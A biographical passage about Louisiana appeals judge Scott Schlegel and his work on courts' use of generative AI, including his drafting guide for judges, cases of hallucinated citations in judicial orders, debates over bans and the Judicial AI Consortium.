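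John Weimer, the chief justice of Louisiana, nominated him. According to the Madison Journal, Weimer's reasons were that Schlegel had made courts more convenient to use, provided resources for lawyers and litigants, and offered more efficient ways to get through the court process. Weimer wrote that these projects "have not only changed court systems, but are changing lives". Jennifer Eagan, a lawyer who worked with the state's district judges, also nominated him and praised the Reentry Court and Swift and Certain Probation.

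The nominators were Schlegel's colleagues and knew his work well, so their praise is more informative than a line in a biography. Weimer and Judge Brady O'Callaghan had been among the Commission's first members, and O'Callaghan praised Schlegel for asking other judges for their views "without clamoring for credit". The nominators' praise is good evidence that senior judges trusted him, which helps explain how he got a dozen courts to accept a website he couldn't force on them. It is weaker evidence of results, because nominators try to make the best case for their candidate. The Commission was also only about a year old, and part of the praise was for calendars and online forms that had not yet been added to the new websites.

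The ABA Journal included him in its 2021 class of Legal Rebels, and Moran's accompanying profile at least includes the view of Fleming, the public defender. Fastcase, a legal research company, put him on its 2022 list of fifty innovators, citing much the same projects as Moran. The Federalist Society's biography says he recently joined the Louisiana Justice Hall of Fame.

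## Generative AI in judges' chambers

Schlegel joined the appeals court in August 2023, about nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI can summarise a brief or draft an order in seconds, but it also produces hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, such as an invented case or quotation. Appeals judges spend most of their time reading and writing, so the technology could help with far more of Schlegel's new job than his old one, but it could also do more damage in the new job.

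### From court software to AI

Schlegel's first campaign on AI was about lawyers' use of it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Some judges then banned AI in filings or ordered lawyers to disclose it. Schlegel told Smith and Sanders that as soon as *Mata* came out, he wrote an open letter urging judges across the country not to issue such orders. He argued that lawyers are already responsible for whatever they sign and that judges don't ask whether a paralegal wrote it.

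Schlegel wrote the letter with ChatGPT, which turned two paragraphs of his views into cleaner prose that he then edited. He explained this to Smith in *Judge Scott Schlegel Talks ChatGPT, Transforming the Courtroom, and More with Everlaw*, an interview by a legal software company from about February 2024. The Louisiana Supreme Court also decided against a new rule and reminded lawyers of their existing duties. Schlegel's position has since shifted a little. By March 2026 he was so tired of fake citations that he wanted every lawyer to be required to take an hour of AI training.

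Shortly before the Everlaw interview, the American Bar Association (ABA) appointed Schlegel to the advisory council of its AI task force. By the time of the interview, he also had a podcast and a Substack newsletter. In December 2025, he told The Geek in Review, a legal technology podcast, that AI writes the first draft of his articles from his ideas and that he then edits it for 30 minutes. By then, he was also on the Louisiana State Bar Association's AI task force.

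Much of his early writing was about deepfakes, meaning convincing fake recordings or images. He feared that someone could clone a spouse's voice to fake a threatening voicemail, play it to a judge and get a protective order that kept the spouse away from their children for months. A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check evidence before they offer it.

Schlegel connects AI with his earlier work mainly through court administration. His advice in 2024 was "Go back to the basics. Optimize what we have, implement what we don't have." He wanted courts to get rid of wire baskets and free Gmail accounts before they worried about AI. In 2025 he said AI tools would "help us run our business better", and he describes his calendars and reminders in nearly the same words, "run your business better". His earlier work is less directly connected with using AI to draft opinions.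 In his guide for judges, he assumes a cheap subscription and no technical staff, much as with his online court, but this comparison is an inference that he does not make himself.

The Sedona Conference published the first guidelines he helped write for judges, *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, in February 2025. ABA Journal credits them to Schlegel, four other judges and a computer science professor, all members of a working group of the ABA task force. The guidelines are short, avoid technical language and start from the principle that judicial authority belongs to the judge, not the software. Suggested uses include routine administrative orders, standard court notices and translations.

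### *AI in Chambers*, applied to one case

The Sedona guidelines give an overview, but *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) goes much further and sets out ten phases for drafting with AI, with prompts that a judge can copy. Version 1.1, dated September 2025, is Schlegel's personal guide and not a policy of his court. When he released the guide in his newsletter, he wrote that for many judges "waiting may be the right choice".

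The guide works best for writ applications, which in Louisiana ask an appeals court to review a trial judge's ruling, often before the case has ended. Suppose a shopper slips on water in a supermarket and sues. The supermarket asks for summary judgment, arguing that she can't show how long the water had been on the floor. She responds with an employee's testimony that a freezer had leaked that morning. The trial judge lets the case continue, and the supermarket files a writ application.

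Before using AI, the appeals judge reads the filings and the record, identifies the errors the supermarket alleges, does some legal research and decides whether the case is suitable for AI. She then asks the software for a bench memo, an internal summary that helps a judge prepare to decide a case. In her prompts, she requests both sides' arguments, a timeline, the disputed facts and what each party thinks each exhibit proves, and she tells the software not to take a position.

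The judge then runs what Schlegel calls the "AI alignment test" to check whether the software has interpreted the case correctly. The judge asks it for the strongest argument for the trial judge's ruling, then the strongest against. In this case the first should rely on the employee's testimony, and the second on the lack of evidence that the leak reached the aisle where the shopper fell. The judge also asks which facts one side emphasises and the other ignores, and which arguments appear only in the supermarket's last filing, when the shopper could no longer answer them.

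If the memo places the freezer in the same aisle as the fall, but the employee never said where the freezer was, the judge corrects the error and logs it so that her staff learn what the software tends to get wrong.

The software drafts a ruling only after the court has chosen a result. If the panel decides to leave the trial judge's ruling in place, the prompt states that result and the reasons for it. The judge revises the draft, using her earlier rulings as models for its tone, and has the software look for doubtful citations and overstatements. People then run the citations through a legal database such as Westlaw or Lexis and compare every factual statement with the record. The second check matters as much as the first. If the mistake about the freezer had slipped back into the draft, someone would have to read the transcript to find it, because a citation check doesn't cover the facts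 of the case.

In the last two phases, the judge's staff review each month whether AI saved time and whether rulings made with it were as good as the others, and they keep a library of prompts that worked. Schlegel doesn't seem to have published any results from such a review.

Schlegel says judges should never upload sealed or confidential filings to a public AI platform. He recommends enterprise software with strong privacy and audit controls. But most filings are public, so he accepts that some judges will use ordinary paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He says they should turn off the setting that lets the company train its models on their material, use the memory feature only in an account nobody else uses, and never share a link to a chat.

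The guide has no specific rule on entering an unreleased decision into an AI tool. The supermarket's filings may be public, but the panel's decision isn't until the court releases it, and the drafting prompt contains both the decision and the reasons. A judge using an ordinary subscription would be giving an outside company the result before the parties had it.

Schlegel also says judges shouldn't rely on AI to resolve an unclear legal standard or interpret a controlling precedent, a limit he holds as a matter of principle. He warns that ordinary commercial tools may fail on long records, so an appeal after a full trial may need more advanced software. That warning is about products from 2025 and will matter less as they improve. According to ABA Journal, he already uses AI to search long records and summarise testimony, with citations to the record.

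### When a judge's error "becomes the law"

Schlegel thinks judges need to be more careful with AI than lawyers do. If a lawyer cites an invented case, a court can fine the lawyer or throw out the filing. "When judges do it, it becomes the law," he told the ABA Journal.

A signed order binds the people in the case immediately, even if it contains mistakes. A trial judge's order doesn't bind other judges, but trial courts generally follow the published opinions of the appeals court above them, so the argument is strongest for appeals judges like Schlegel.

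On July 20, 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the law that weren't in it, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. Wingate (2025) told the federal courts' administrative office in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity, and that someone had filed an early draft before his staff reviewed it.

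The state's lawyers pointed out the errors within two days, and Wingate replaced the order, but the corrected version still cited a case that doesn't exist. He later blocked the law for longer with a preliminary injunction. On October 22, 2026, the federal Fifth Circuit vacated that injunction and gave the case to another judge, citing "extraordinarily grave errors". The state can enforce the law again while the case proceeds (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

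Schlegel is right that a judge's mistake has force before anyone corrects it. Wingate's first order blocked a state law even though parts of the order were fictitious. But it did not become lasting law, because the appeals court eventually lifted the injunction and removed Wingate from the case. AI doesn't fully explain that outcome. The court also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, and one of the three judges joined only the final paragraph of the opinion, which ordered the result.

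The penalties differed in the way Schlegel describes. The same federal court, the Fifth Circuit (2026), had fined a lawyer $2,500 in February for filing an unchecked AI-written brief and then not being forthcoming about it. Wingate was taken off the case but not sanctioned.

The Mississippi errors came to light because the state's lawyers knew who the parties were and had reason to object. A tenant or parent without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case or suspect that a judge has cited a fake one. If nobody appeals in time, the order normally stands. A Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree after finding that the trial judge's order relied on fake cases. But Schlegel told Smith and Sanders about a Georgia order that he believed a higher court had left in place because nobody had objected to its fake cases. He admitted he hadn't looked at it closely. A lawyer had drafted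 that order, as is common in trial courts, and the judge had signed it without checking.

In March 2026 Schlegel knew of only three judicial orders or opinions with hallucinations. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* reported that the researcher Damien Charlotin had found more than 1,700 cases involving them, presumably mostly in filings by lawyers and litigants. The difference is little evidence of how careful judges are, because judges and opposing lawyers check filings for mistakes, but nobody routinely checks orders once a judge has signed them. If nobody appeals an order, the human check at the end of Schlegel's process may be the only one it gets.

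### Banning AI in chambers

Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a June 2025 ruling after lawyers found errors in it, blamed an intern's use of generative AI, and banned his staff from using it for research or drafting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

There is a good case for a ban. It is easy to explain, keeps unreleased decisions out of outside software, and ensures that any reasoning in an opinion came from a person. The parties lose only the time that AI would have saved, and there is little evidence on how much that is. Judge Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, timed himself writing a 130-page ruling in the usual way and then had AI draft the findings of fact. He estimated that AI could have cut the wait from ten months to two. But he ran the experiment after releasing his own ruling,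 when he knew the record thoroughly and could spot mistakes quickly, so a judge new to the case would probably save less time.

A ban is hard to enforce. Neals said that the intern's law school already prohibited AI in internships, and the intern used it anyway. Schlegel assumes that staff everywhere use it. His own court lets staff use approved products in certain situations if they tell their judge. They then have less reason to hide their use, which seems to make mistakes easier to catch than under a ban. A ban also has to define AI, which is getting harder as legal databases add it to ordinary features. Even the citation checker that Wingate's staff normally used had AI in it.

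In a survey of 112 judges by Northwestern University researchers, 60% had used at least one AI tool, though just over 22% used one weekly or daily. The sample is small, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. When Judge Samuel Thumma of Arizona, another author of the Sedona guidelines, asks audiences of judges, about half say they have knowingly used AI.

Schlegel would ban AI completely from one task, deciding cases. He argues that people in court haven't agreed to let software decide their case, unlike two companies that choose an AI arbitrator. He doesn't want a parent to lose custody because a judge used Grok when Claude would have reached the opposite result. This objection doesn't depend on hallucinations, so it would still apply if AI became more accurate.

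### How a summary can steer a judge

AI can influence a judge's decision even when she makes it herself. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel warns that AI tends to build an argument around whatever conclusion a question implies. That helps a lawyer who has already chosen a side, but it can strengthen a judge's first impression before she has considered the alternatives. Tom Martin (2026), who built the chatbot for Jefferson Parish's probationers, argues in *The AI Law Professor* that a first draft shapes the decisions that come after it, and that an AI draft is especially seductive because it looks like a lawyer's work.

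For this reason Schlegel opposes giving AI the briefs and asking for a first draft. He makes an exception for very simple rulings, where the judge supplies the answer, the facts and the law.

But the bench memo comes before any draft, and it can steer a judge too. In the supermarket case, a memo could be accurate in every sentence and still open with the missing evidence about the water and not mention the leaking freezer until the fourth paragraph. Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, gave Thomson Reuters a similar example. When asked for the legal framework in a job discrimination case, an AI tool may draw more on articles from the employers' side, because larger firms publish more. She calls the result "a subtle tilt in perspective" and thinks it is harder to detect than a fake citation.

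Schlegel's answer is to read the case first and then test the software on both sides' arguments. This is a good answer for a judge who does it properly, because she can compare the memo with her own understanding of the case. Judges usually have less protection against a law clerk's memo, which can be slanted in the same way.

It isn't enough by itself, though. In the alignment test, the judge questions the same software that wrote the memo, so if it missed a fact the first time, it may miss it again. The guide has no step in which the judge writes down her tentative view and the most important facts before she sees the memo, which would make a later shift easier to notice. On an appeals panel, the memo might also go to two colleagues who have read less of the record. Schlegel told The Geek in Review that with practice the ten steps will probably become three, but he didn't name them. A busy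 judge would be most tempted to drop the first reading because it takes the longest, yet the rest of the process depends on it.

In *Beyond "Human in the Loop"*, Schlegel criticises the idea that AI is safe as long as some person is involved. He now talks about the "right human in the loop", someone who knows the subject well enough to notice a bad answer. As a new prosecutor, he made an elaborate PowerPoint of the DNA evidence for a murder trial. It confused everybody, because he knew the software but not how to try a murder case, and the senior prosecutor had the opposite problem. He therefore worries more about young lawyers and judges using AI than older ones, and suggests that judges start with questions whose answers they already know.

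### The Judicial AI Consortium

On January 23, 2026, Schlegel announced the Judicial AI Consortium (JAIC), a forum where judges can discuss AI among themselves. Braswell came up with the idea and recruited Schlegel and Rodriguez as the other founders. She had been writing a newsletter about AI but also wanted to learn from other judges, according to Sherman's *Judicial AI Consortium Aims to Set the Record Straight*.

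Only state and federal judges in the United States can join the JAIC. ABA Journal's *New group focuses on judges' use of artificial intelligence* quotes Braswell's view that judges will speak more candidly without lawyers present. Members can compare tools, settings and court policies, or ask what Schlegel calls stupid questions. The group doesn't record its meetings.

More than a hundred judges came to the first meeting, on February 25. In March the founders added informal sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, and about 20 judges attended the first. More than 200 had signed up by the end of the month, and another large meeting was due in April. Nobody seems to have published a later count. The early interest is impressive for a group that had sent only a couple of emails, but signing up takes little effort, and there is no evidence yet on whether members use AI more carefully than other judges.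 All three founders favour using AI, so a judge inclined towards a ban may hear less support for that view there.

Judges have good reasons to want privacy. In a footnote to an election law decision in February 2026, Edith Jones, a judge on the federal Fifth Circuit, discussed an interview in which Rodriguez had described using AI. According to eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous* (2026), the footnote hinted that he had handed over his legal judgment to the software. Jones conceded that it was "uncertain" whether the interview was about the case before her. Other judges could easily conclude that it is safer not to talk about AI in public. Their silence would be a loss for the parties, who have an interest in knowing how judges use AI.

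Schlegel continues to talk about AI. In January 2026 he reorganised his website around AI resources for judges and lawyers. In July he told Axios, "We didn't shut down Zoom court because one lawyer showed up as a cat." William & Mary Law School's *AI & Courts* (2026), the programme for a conference that October, lists him on a panel with judges from Quebec, Brazil and the United Kingdom about how judges would like to be able to use AI. Nobody seems to have published what he said there, and none of his judicial opinions appears to deal with AI.

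His court is adopting AI more slowly than he would like. By March 2026 it had asked the legislature to fund its own AI server, though Schlegel joked that a broken boiler could still use up the money. The server would help staff lawyers with civil cases and the clerk's office with new filings.
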